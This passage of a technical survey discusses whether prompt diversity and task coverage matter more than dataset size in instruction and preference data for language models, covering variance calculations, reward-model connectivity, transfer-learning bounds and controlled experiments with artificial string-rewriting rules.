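# Prompt Diversity and Task Coverage versus Dataset Size in Instruction and Preference Data

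## What is counted: tasks, prompts, responses and comparisons

Developers most often use two kinds of dataset, instruction data and preference data, to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. A pretrained model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, rather than to do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it again on a much smaller collection of prompts, which are the texts that a user or a dataset gives the model. In instruction data each prompt comes with a good response, and in preference data each comes with two or more responses and a judgement about which is better.

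Instruction and preference datasets are expensive to build, and people usually compare them by size. Many researchers argue that size is the wrong measure because covering more distinct prompts, tasks and domains (subject areas such as medicine or politics) teaches a model more than just adding examples does. The dispute can be hard to follow because "size" and "diversity" each stand for several quantities.

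### What the datasets contain and how developers train on them

An item of instruction data can be very short. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, give the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the response "Le chien court." Other items are more open-ended. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as typical of what customers send.

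A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. In an example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life, with three examples. One response repeats three times that the money supply will increase. The other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, marks it as better.

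Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest use of such data. The developer trains the model to make each response more probable given its prompt.

Preference pairs serve two methods. In the older one the developer first trains a reward model, which gives any response a score. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, which documents an openly released family of models, write out the standard objective. For a prompt *x* with a chosen response *c* and a rejected response *r*, training adjusts the reward model *R* to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

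log σ( R(x, c) − R(x, r) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses get equal scores, the predicted chance that the chosen one is better is 50%. If the chosen one scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a pair gives no direct information about how responses to different prompts compare.

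The developer then uses the reward model for reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the language model to favor higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces the score R(x, y) in the formula above with β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to response *y*, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and β is a constant. Training raises the ratio π / π₀ for the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

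Ouyang and colleagues ran instruction tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning in sequence, with a separate dataset for each. They used about 13,000 training prompts with human-written responses for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts with human rankings of model responses for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning dataset contains only prompts, because the model generates the responses and the reward model scores them.

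### The quantities behind "size"

Ouyang and colleagues report dataset sizes in prompts. Others count responses, comparisons or individual scores, and these counts can differ by more than a factor of ten for the same data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. This produced 255,864 responses, which yielded 340,025 comparisons. GPT-4 scored every response on four aspects and wrote a critique of each response, so the paper can describe the same dataset as containing over a million pieces of feedback.

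At least four quantities are in play:

- Tasks are kinds of request, such as summarising or fixing code. One task can have any number of prompts.
- Unique prompts are the distinct prompts in the dataset. Their number does not show how different they are from one another.
- Responses per prompt is usually one in instruction data and at least two in preference data.
- Comparisons per prompt depends on the number of responses and on how many of the possible pairs the builder keeps. With *k* responses there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give up to six.

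"Example count" means the total number of training items, including those that share a prompt. Adding tasks, prompts, responses or comparisons can raise it. Lambert and colleagues made versions of UltraFeedback with 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, all from the same roughly 64,000 prompts. The largest has about six pairs per prompt.

A dataset with many pairs can also cover only one task. In Cui and colleagues' comparison of datasets, OpenAI's summarisation data has 92,858 pairs, about five times as many as OpenAssistant's 17,966, which come from general conversation written by volunteers.

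Tasks are the hardest of the four to count, because the number depends on how the dataset's builder separates one task from another. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) groups 1,616 tasks, with about 5 million items, into 76 types and 33 domains. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their customers' requests into ten use cases. Comparing two datasets' task counts means little unless the same person sorted both.

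Adding up dataset sizes across training stages can also count the same prompts more than once. The preference mix for the smallest Tülu 3 model has 271,409 items, of which at least 116,355 reuse prompts from the instruction-tuning mix.

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 responses. Here are three ways to spend the budget:

| Design | Tasks | Unique prompts | Responses per prompt | Possible comparisons |
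|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks with 1,000 prompts each | 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 tasks with 10 prompts each | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,500 prompts with 4 responses each | Up to 2,500 | 2,500 | 4 | 15,000 |

The 10-task and 1,000-task designs have the same number of items and unique prompts, so they are equally diverse when measured by unique prompts, even though one has a hundred times as many tasks. A design with 2,500 prompts and four responses to each has a quarter as many prompts but allows up to six comparisons per prompt. Its size could accurately be reported as 2,500 prompts, 10,000 responses or 15,000 comparisons. These units are not interchangeable for learning, because a new prompt and another response to an existing prompt reduce different sources of error.

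### Three senses of "more diverse"

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) informally describes diversity as the "self-similarity" or "coverage" of data, which are two different ideas. Prompt diversity is how much the prompts differ from one another in topic, task and form, and a reader can judge it from the dataset alone. Coverage is how much of the range of requests users will make is represented in the training data, so judging it requires some knowledge of the users.

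A dataset can contain diverse tasks and still cover its users' requests poorly. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of many kinds of public language-processing tasks. They compared the resulting models with a baseline instruction-tuned on their own prompts, using prompts from OpenAI's customers as the test. The T0 model won 26.8% of the comparisons and the FLAN model 29.8%. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the customers' requests, while classification, a staple of the public compilations, made up only 3.5%. The two compilations also differ from customer data in the style of their responses, so poor coverage is probably not the whole explanation.

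People may mean any of three things when they say that one dataset is more diverse than another. Suppose a dataset contains only the request to translate "The dog runs" into French.

Adding "The cat sleeps" and a thousand similar sentences to a dataset gives it more unique prompts but barely changes the subject matter or the task. Rewording prompts has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their datasets, and most of these change the phrasing of a request but not the task.

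Adding sentences from medical leaflets, contracts and football reports widens the range of topics. The task is still only translation, but the data now covers vocabulary and subjects that the short sentences lacked.

Adding requests to summarise a letter, find an error in a program or plan a meal increases the number of kinds of task. This can take very few new prompts, as the 1,000-task design shows.

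Many papers that make claims about diversity test only the number of unique prompts. In *Tülu 3*, for example, Lambert and colleagues trained with DPO on growing numbers of unique prompts, and separately on growing numbers of pairs from a fixed set of prompts. These experiments help show whether new prompts help more than new pairs, but not whether the new prompts helped by adding new topics, by adding new tasks, or just by being new. Cui and colleagues credit the "diversity" of UltraFeedback with helping their reward model generalise, but they compare that model with others that had different base models and training data. The comparison supports the dataset as a whole but does not isolate the effect of its breadth.

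### Seen tasks, unseen tasks and chat benchmarks

Whether breadth helps also depends on the test. A test on seen tasks uses new examples of the kinds of task in the training data, such as new sentences to translate for a model trained on translation. A test on unseen tasks uses kinds of task that the developer kept out of training.

Researchers differ on how strictly to keep test tasks out of training. Some count a task as unseen if its dataset was absent from training, even when a near-identical one was present. Wei and colleagues were stricter and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. Wang and colleagues set aside 154 test tasks in 12 categories and dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for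 their English tests.

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that data quality matters most for performance on material like the training data, while diversity matters most out-of-distribution, on material that differs from the training data in topic, task or form. If that is right, a study that tests only on tasks seen in training will tend to show little benefit from diversity, even if the benefit on other tasks is large.

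The same distinction applies to reward models. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three older preference datasets. The extra data raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.2 percentage points on test comparisons from those three datasets. On a fourth dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which neither model had trained on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. This is a single experiment with one base model, but testing only on the first three datasets would have greatly overstated how much the extra data helped on new material.

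Many studies also report scores on general benchmarks that imitate everyday use. Three names recur:

- IFEval checks obedience to explicit constraints. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as "write 450 to 500 words".
- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues designed it for scoring by people or by a strong model acting as judge.
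- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response to each instruction with a baseline model's, and the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model.

IFEval needs no judge, but it can end up testing models on kinds of task they were trained on. Lambert and colleagues generated training data from IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, so they also built a second test, IFEval-OOD, to check whether their models could handle other constraints. IFBench, a newer and harder benchmark, has 58 kinds, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

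Benchmarks that use a model as judge tend to favor long responses. When Dubois and colleagues asked one model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, its AlpacaEval score rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They fitted a regression to estimate the score if both responses had the same length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. If a broader dataset also has longer responses, a gain in the uncorrected score may come from length rather than breadth.

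### The two claims at issue

The case for breadth consists of two claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. The first is that the breadth of an instruction-tuning dataset is a better predictor than its number of examples of how well the resulting model follows instructions. The second is that the breadth of prompts in preference data is a better predictor than the number of comparisons of how well a reward model judges responses to unfamiliar prompts.

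Testing either claim requires changing breadth and example count separately, but ordinary experiments often change both. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on carefully selected subsets scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the full dataset. It infers both that instruction following depends on sufficient coverage and that keeping the scale of the data matters more than choosing a smaller, better subset. But the full dataset has both more examples and wider coverage, so the result fits either explanation. A cleaner comparison would hold the number of items fixed and change only the number of tasks, as in the first two designs for the 10,000-response budget.

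## Why new prompts and more answers to old prompts teach different things

A developer adding a few training items can write new prompts or collect more responses to old ones. A new prompt adds information about what users ask, while another response to an old prompt adds information about the range of good answers to that request. A short calculation shows how much each contributes, and similar reasoning applies to preference pairs and whole tasks.

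### Variance between prompts and within a prompt

Instruction tuning lowers a model's average loss on the training set. The loss on one item is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the response. The developer wants a low average loss over all the requests users might make, and the training average is an estimate of that broader average. Noise in the estimate can push the model in the wrong direction.

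The noise has two sources. The between-prompt variance measures how much the loss, averaged over all the good responses to each prompt, varies from prompt to prompt, since some prompts are harder for the model than others. The within-prompt variance measures how much the loss varies among responses to the same prompt. It is likely to be larger for a request to write a short poem about autumn, which has countless good responses, than for a request to translate "The dog runs" into French, which has very few.

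Suppose the developer samples *m* prompts independently from those that users send and collects *K* responses to each. The average loss on one prompt's responses differs from the overall average partly because that prompt is unusually easy or hard, which contributes the between-prompt variance. It also differs because *K* responses are only a sample of the possible ones, which contributes the within-prompt variance divided by *K*. These two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over *m* independent prompts then divides the sum by *m*:

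variance = (between + within / K) / m

New prompts shrink both terms, while extra responses to the same prompts shrink only the "within" term. With 100 prompts, the variance cannot fall below the between-prompt variance divided by 100, however many responses the developer collects.

If the budget limits only the number of responses, one response per prompt is always best. Suppose the budget is 10,000 responses, as in the previous section, the between-prompt variance is 1, and the within-prompt variance is 4. With 10,000 prompts and one response each, the variance is 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005. With 2,500 prompts and four responses each, it is 2 / 2,500 = 0.0008, which is worse even though most of the variance is within prompts.

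The argument for several responses therefore depends on prompts costing something. They often do, because people have to write, filter or license them, while a model can generate extra responses cheaply. Let a prompt cost *a*, a response cost *b* and the whole budget be *C*. The developer can then afford m = C / (a + bK) prompts, and the variance becomes:

variance = (a·between + b·within + b·between·K + a·within / K) / C

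The terms a·between and b·within do not depend on *K*. Of the others, b·between·K rises with *K* and a·within / K falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of responses per prompt:

K = √( (within × a) / (between × b) )

Two invented cases show how the rule works. In the first, the prompts are short factual questions. They cover very different subjects, so the between-prompt variance is 4, but each has roughly one right answer, so the within-prompt variance is 1. A prompt and a response each cost 1. The rule gives K = √(1/4) = 0.5, so the developer should collect one response per prompt, the minimum. In the second case, the prompts are programming problems with many valid solutions. The between-prompt variance is 1, the within-prompt variance is 4, a prompt costs 4 and a response costs 1. The rule gives K = √16 = 4, so the developer should collect four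 responses per prompt.

| Responses per prompt | Factual questions: prompts | Factual questions: variance × 1,000 | Programming: prompts | Programming: variance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 2.8 | 720 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 3.8 | 600 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 720 | 5.9 | 450 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 400 | 10.3 | 300 | 5.0 |

Choosing the wrong *K* does little harm in the programming case, where two or eight responses per prompt are only slightly worse than four. But for the factual questions, using eight nearly quadruples the variance.

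### Tests of the rule

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, derive the same rule and test it. They also work out when a second response is worth buying at all. Since *K* has to be a whole number, two responses beat one only if within / between is greater than 2b / a. (The condition in the paper's main text has a misprint, which the appendix corrects.)

They then use the variance to bound how far a model's training loss can be from its true average loss. If no loss exceeds *B*, then for a fixed model and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most:

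√( 2 (between + within / K) ln(2/δ) / m ) + 2B ln(2/δ) / (3m)

Even unlimited responses per prompt can shrink the square-root term by at most a factor of √(1 + within / between). A second bound covers every model that training could produce, which matters because training chooses the model using the same data. Like the first, it has some terms that shrink only as the number of prompts grows and others that shrink with the total number of responses.

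Amin and colleagues checked the rule in a simulation where the correct distribution of responses was known. Each "prompt" was a list of five random numbers, and the responses clustered around three equally likely values. A prompt cost 4, a response cost 1 and the budget was 400, enough for 80 prompts with one response each or 20 prompts with 16 each. Under the rule, about 5.3 responses per prompt should have been best. Averaged over eight runs, test loss was lowest with six to eight responses per prompt.

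They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on four real datasets. For each dataset, they estimated the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance. They then measured how much the loss on held-out responses fell when they trained on two randomly chosen responses per prompt instead of one.

| Dataset | Within / between | Best K if a prompt costs 10 responses | Fall in loss from a second response |
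|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 3.3 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 1.1 | 1.8% |

Datasets with higher ratios generally gained more, as the rule implies, but there are only four datasets and the bottom two are in the wrong order. Under the whole-number condition, a second response per prompt is worthwhile for CodeContests once a prompt costs about twice as much as a response. For UltraFeedback, a prompt must cost about 15 times as much.

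These runs kept the prompts the same, so the model trained on two responses per prompt had twice as many training items. They show that a second response helps when the number of prompts stays the same, but not that it is a better use of a fixed budget than a new prompt. Only the simulation tested that tradeoff.

The choice of measure also matters. Loss on held-out responses shows how well a model matches the whole range of answers in the dataset, but a developer may care more about getting one good answer. On CodeContests, training on two random responses raised the share of problems the model solved within 16 attempts from 14% to 17%, while the share it solved in a single attempt hardly changed (4.19% against 4.13%). Training on the two responses that a reward model scored highest gave a slightly worse loss than training on two random ones, but the model solved 19% of problems within 16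 attempts.

### When new prompts are really extra responses

The formula treats prompts as independent samples of what users ask. Reworded versions of one request are not independent, so a dataset can have many unique prompts but a much smaller effective *m*. Amin and colleagues argue that these near-duplicates act like extra responses to a single prompt, and that this may explain why very large, repetitive datasets can work well with only one response per prompt.

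One experiment used 1,000 requests, each in four wordings, with four responses to each wording. Training on one wording and one response gave a loss of 1.691. Adding three more responses to the same wording lowered it to 1.622. Four wordings with a different response to each gave 1.616, almost the same despite four times as many unique prompts. Four wordings with near-identical responses gave 1.630.

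The paper describes this last result as substantially weaker, but it is about four-fifths of the improvement that the four different responses produced. Four wordings of a request and four answers to one wording gave nearly the same result, which matters more for measuring datasets. This suggests that rewording a prompt helps about as much as answering it again, which a count of unique prompts would not show.

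### Comparisons that cannot determine a reward

More data can also fail to help because it never varies what the model needs to learn. Preference data is an example. The reward-model objective from the previous section comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another is σ applied to the difference between their scores.

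Suppose the score depends on just two features of a response, its length and its accuracy:

r = w₁ · length + w₂ · accuracy

A judge's preference then depends on w₁ times the difference in length plus w₂ times the difference in accuracy. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons in which the two responses differ in length but are always equally accurate. In these comparisons w₂ is always multiplied by zero, so values of 2, 0 and −2 fit the data equally well. But for a new pair of equally long responses, one of them a unit more accurate, these values give the more accurate response an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of winning, respectively.

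Ten thousand more comparisons of the same kind would provide no information about w₂. If the true w₁ is 1 and the lengths always differ by one unit, they would reduce the standard error of w₁ (the typical size of the error in its estimate) from about 0.023 to 0.016. But 100 comparisons in which only accuracy differs, also by one unit, would estimate w₂ with a standard error of about 0.23 if its true value is also 1. This is enough to be confident that accuracy counts in a response's favor.

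New prompts can provide this kind of variation. Responses to requests for birthday greetings rarely differ in factual accuracy, so a developer who has only such prompts will learn little about accuracy by collecting more responses to them. If the existing prompts include factual questions, though, the developer could get this variation without new prompts by deliberately collecting some inaccurate responses.

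### Connectivity and margin

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this idea into a number, which they call connectivity. Take any two reward functions *f* and *g* that the model could learn, and write Δf for the difference between the scores that *f* gives to the two responses in a pair. Connectivity is:

λ = the minimum, over all f and g, of [ average of (Δf − Δg)² on the training comparisons ] / [ variance of (f − g) over the test responses ]

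The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the test responses. Connectivity is low when two functions nearly agree on all the training data but disagree on the test, because the training data then cannot show which one is right. Connectivity is therefore a formal version of coverage. There is also a version for any set of test comparisons, in which the denominator is the average of (Δf − Δg)² on the test pairs.

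For rewards that are linear in a set of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the feature differences in training with those in the test. In the two-feature example it is easy to calculate with the version for test comparisons. Suppose that half of the test pairs differ only in length and half only in accuracy, always by one unit:

- With 10,000 training comparisons that vary only length, connectivity is 0.
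- Adding 100 comparisons that vary only accuracy raises it to about 0.02.
- With 5,050 comparisons of each kind, it is 1, even though the total is the same as in the 0.02 case.

Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity to guarantee a minimum accuracy, which is the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The reasoning starts from the fact that a model orders a pair correctly if its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference. The definition of connectivity limits how large errors can be on the test, given the errors on the training comparisons. More training comparisons reduce those errors. With high probability, and for any threshold *k*, the result is:

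accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true score difference is at least k) − D · Comp / (k² λ)

Here *D* is a constant. *Comp* is larger for more flexible classes of reward model and usually falls in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of comparisons. In that case, a dataset with half the connectivity needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If connectivity is zero, the formula gives no guarantee at any dataset size.

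Margin is the size of the true score difference between two responses, so it determines which pairs differ by at least *k*. If all the margins in a test were half as large, *k* would have to halve to include the same share of pairs, and the subtracted term would become four times larger. Pairs with small margins therefore need much better estimates than pairs with large ones.

Pukdee and colleagues tested margin and connectivity on small artificial problems with 16 items and a known reward. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when comparisons were scarce, though the advantage shrank as data grew. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee accurate results. They expected this because connectivity depends on the worst possible pair of reward functions, which may have nothing to do with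 the true reward. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. On real preference datasets, connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that margin alone did not.

Some errors remain even with large amounts of well-connected data, because the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the dataset, for example if the developer made each chosen response by editing the rejected one. When Pukdee and colleagues simulated data that broke the model's assumptions and trained on 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 0.066, compared with 0.028 for data that fit the model.

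### What more tasks add

The variance calculation also extends to tasks. If a developer samples *T* tasks, *m* prompts for each and *K* responses to each prompt, the variance of the average loss is:

between tasks / T + between prompts / (T·m) + within prompts / (T·m·K)

Suppose all three variances are 1 and each prompt has one response. The previous section's design with 10 tasks and 1,000 prompts per task has a variance of about 0.1. The design with 1,000 tasks and 10 prompts per task has a variance of about 0.0012, even though it uses the same number of prompts and responses. The second design's advantage would disappear if the model's loss were the same on every task.

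This calculation is about estimating average loss, but developers usually want a model that can do tasks that were not in the training data. Learning theorists have studied this as the problem of learning something that many tasks share. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) uses handwriting as an example. Straightening and resizing the images helps with recognising every character, so a system that has learned this step from some characters will recognise new ones more easily. A system trained on only one task will probably learn a step that suits only that task.

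For systems that learn a set of features shared by all tasks, Baxter shows that the number of examples needed for each task grows like:

A + S / T

*T* is the number of tasks, *A* is the number of examples a task would need if the system already had the right features, and *S* measures how complex the possible sets of features are. The number of tasks needed for the features to work on new tasks grows in proportion to *S*.

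For example, ignoring constants, if *A* is 10 and *S* is 10,000, a single task needs 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 110, or 11,000 in total. With 1,000 tasks, each needs 20, or 20,000 in total. Adding tasks reduces the number of examples each one needs but increases the total.

*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) gives a bound of the same form. Adding tasks helps a great deal when *S* is much larger than *A*, but when *A* is much larger, learning many tasks takes about as many examples per task as learning one. Baxter also warns that an upper bound on the number of examples cannot prove that many tasks are better than one, since the true requirement could be lower. He proves a matching lower bound, but only for a class of neural networks with yes-or-no features.

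Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, separate the effects of tasks and examples more fully. They consider a model that learns a shared representation from *T* tasks with *n* examples each, and then learns a new task from *q* examples. With *S* now standing for the complexity of the shared representation and *A* for the complexity of the part that is specific to each task, the extra error on the new task is roughly:

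(1/ν) · √( (S + T·A) / (n·T) ) + √( A / q )

ν (nu) measures task diversity, defined here as how well the training tasks cover the features in the shared representation. More examples per task reduce the term under the first square root but cannot change ν.

With *S* = 10,000 and *A* = 10, the quantity under the first square root is 1.01 for 10 tasks with 1,000 examples each and 2 for 1,000 tasks with 10 examples each. If ν were the same for both, the broader dataset would have the worse guarantee, because the model has to learn 1,000 task-specific parts instead of 10. Breadth helps in this formula only by raising ν.

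Suppose tasks share a representation with 100 features, and each task depends on one weighted combination of them. Ten tasks can provide information about at most ten independent combinations, so at least 90 remain undetermined, and more examples of the same ten tasks cannot fix this. In theory, then, adding tasks should help until they cover the shared features and matter much less after that. Researchers can check this with artificial instructions.

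An older result favors breadth more. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe a 2016 bound by Maurer and colleagues in which the error from learning the shared part falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training tasks, regardless of how many examples each task has. Tripuraneni and colleagues obtain a bound that also improves with more examples per task by assuming that the training tasks are diverse and share the same input distribution.

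### Applying the theory to pretrained models

Instruction data does not fit these assumptions well. Prompts that ask for translations look very different from prompts that ask for bug fixes, so the inputs do not have the same distribution across tasks. The theory also assumes the model has some labelled examples of each new task. Users usually just describe what they want, so *q* is zero and the √(A/q) term gives no guarantee. To handle a new task from its description alone, a model must learn how wording relates to what it should do. This is a plausible reason why a wide range of instructions would help, but the theorems do not cover it.

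The biggest difference is that instruction tuning starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned much of what tasks have in common. If pretraining reduces the remaining *S* from 10,000 to 100 in the example based on Baxter's bound, a single task needs only 110 examples, and learning 100 tasks together saves about 100 examples per task instead of 9,900. Tripuraneni and colleagues mention a familiar example from computer vision, where developers take a network trained on ImageNet images and retrain only its last layers for a new task. If a pretrained language model has learned the shared structure as thoroughly, its developers may gain more from good examples of the tasks they care about than from a wider range of tasks.

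Fine-tuning on several tasks may fill gaps left by pretraining. *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning* (2024) compares a pretrained model's error on a target task with and without such fine-tuning, and finds that the error guarantee can be significantly better with it. The improvement depends on having enough data, on the diversity of the fine-tuning tasks, and on what the paper calls their consistency, which is roughly how well they fit the target task. Adding unrelated tasks could therefore raise diversity and still make the guarantee worse, so the paper uses both diversity and consistency to select a subset of tasks instead of using them all.

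## Controlled experiments with artificial instructions

Adding tasks should matter much less once a dataset covers the features that tasks share. This prediction is hard to test on real instruction data, because real tasks have no clear boundaries and many of them already appear in pretraining data. With artificial instructions, researchers can set the number of different instructions and the number of examples of each separately.

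Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, ran controlled experiments in which the instructions were rules for replacing letters in a string. They extended the work in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), *Only-If* (2024) and *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (2025). All three later papers also train coding models on mixtures of real coding and general-assistant data, and the last two add experiments on general-purpose models.

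### Replacing letters in a string

Each item gives the model a rule and a string of lowercase letters. For example, the rule "iss becomes art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because the model has to replace only the first match. In the main experiments, the strings were 50 letters long and the patterns to replace were 20.

Zhang and colleagues chose this task because Markov algorithms, a formal model of computation from the 1950s, consist of such rules and can carry out any finite computation with a suitable list of them. The models in these experiments apply one rule once, however, so the connection to Markov algorithms is a weak reason to think that the task resembles ordinary instructions.

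The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but were very small, with six layers. They started from random weights, so everything they learned came from the artificial data. Every training set had a million items, but the number of rules varied. A set with 10 rules had 100,000 strings for each rule, and a set with 100,000 rules had 10 strings for each. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 items whose rules were not in its training data.

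Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on unseen rules despite having more than 3,000 examples of each training rule, while models trained on 1,000 rules or more succeeded even with only a handful of examples per rule. Accuracy rose steeply in between. Zhang and colleagues put the jump at around 400 rules but elsewhere in the paper give 500 as the minimum, so the threshold is approximate even for this one task.

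### Rules that do not apply

If a string does not contain the pattern, the model should copy the string unchanged, as with "canada" under the rule "iss becomes art". Zhang and colleagues call these cases no-ops and made them between 10% and 50% of the training data.

Models trained on few rules copied every string, whether or not the rule applied. Copying is easy to learn because it is far more common in the data than any single replacement. A dataset of 100,000 items with 100 rules and 10% no-ops has 10,000 items to copy but only about 900 replacements for each rule. Models trained on more than roughly 400 rules recognised when a rule applied and carried it out correctly. The share of no-ops made little difference.

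Zhang and colleagues scored the two cases separately. This matters because a model that only copied would score 50% overall on a test that was half no-ops, without having learned to follow any rule.

### Uneven numbers of examples

Real datasets contain far more examples of some tasks than of others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues kept the total at a million items but distributed them among 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rules according to a power law, so that a few rules were very common and most were rare.

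The imbalance did little harm with 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply once the distribution became very uneven. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a loss of effective rules. If half of 1,000 rules become too rare to learn from, only 500 remain, which is close to the threshold. A set of 10,000 rules could lose 90% and still have 1,000.

The explanation is plausible, but the cutoff for "too rare" is not. A rule counts as barely visible if it makes up less than 0.1% of the data, which in a set of a million items can still mean up to 1,000 examples. Models trained on 100,000 rules learned to generalize from ten examples of each. Models may therefore learn rare rules poorly because common rules dominate training, rather than because there are too few examples of the rare ones.

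### More rules of one kind

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rules must be varied as well as numerous by allowing only certain patterns in them:

- Repeated patterns repeat each letter, as in "aaabbbccc".
- Periodic patterns repeat a group of letters, as in "abcabc".
- Mirrored patterns alternate a group of letters with its reverse, as in "abccbaabc".

A number *k* sets how many repetitions a pattern must have, so a larger *k* means a narrower family of rules. The models were trained on rules with large *k* and then tested on rules with *k* below 3 or with no restriction.

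Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on a single family could apply unseen rules from that family with the same *k*, but their accuracy outside the family was always zero. Mixing repeated and periodic rules did not help. Models trained on all three families failed to generalize to less restricted rules when they saw 500 rules, but reached high accuracy with 5,000. Generalization became harder as the training rules became more restricted.

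This supports variety over quantity, but it does not show that three families are enough or that two are too few. The papers report only one pair, repeated and periodic rules, so the mirrored family may have contributed something the other two lacked.

Variety in the strings also mattered. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues controlled how many times the pattern appeared in each training string, then tested the model on strings containing the pattern 1 to 20 times. The model still had to replace only the first match. The table gives test accuracy for each number of training rules.

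| Times the pattern appears in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With 500 rules, varied strings raised accuracy from almost zero to 62%. With 1,000 rules, which was enough in the main experiment, models trained on uniform strings still made many mistakes. The number of rules needed therefore depends on how varied the rest of the data is, although no amount of variety in the strings made up for having only 200 rules.

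### Encrypted words and algebra rules on pretrained models

Most pretrained models can already replace part of a string when asked, so the original task cannot be used to measure what fine-tuning adds. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, a harder version. The model had to replace a word in a sentence with another word and encrypt the new word by shifting its letters a given number of places in the alphabet. The training sets had 40,000 items, of which 40% were no-ops.

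The pattern was similar to that of the small models. With few rules, the fine-tuned model handled only the no-ops, and with more rules it learned to replace and encrypt. In an extra test, even with 9,000 instructions in the dataset, removing half of the items unevenly still reduced accuracy, while removing half evenly did no harm. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* reports more generally that the effect of imbalance shrank as the number of rules grew.

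The algebra experiment is closer to ordinary instructions, because the model has to work out how a general rule applies to a particular case. One rule is a² − b² = (a + b) × (a − b), and one input is:

((2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)²)³ + (log(5t) − cos 4k)

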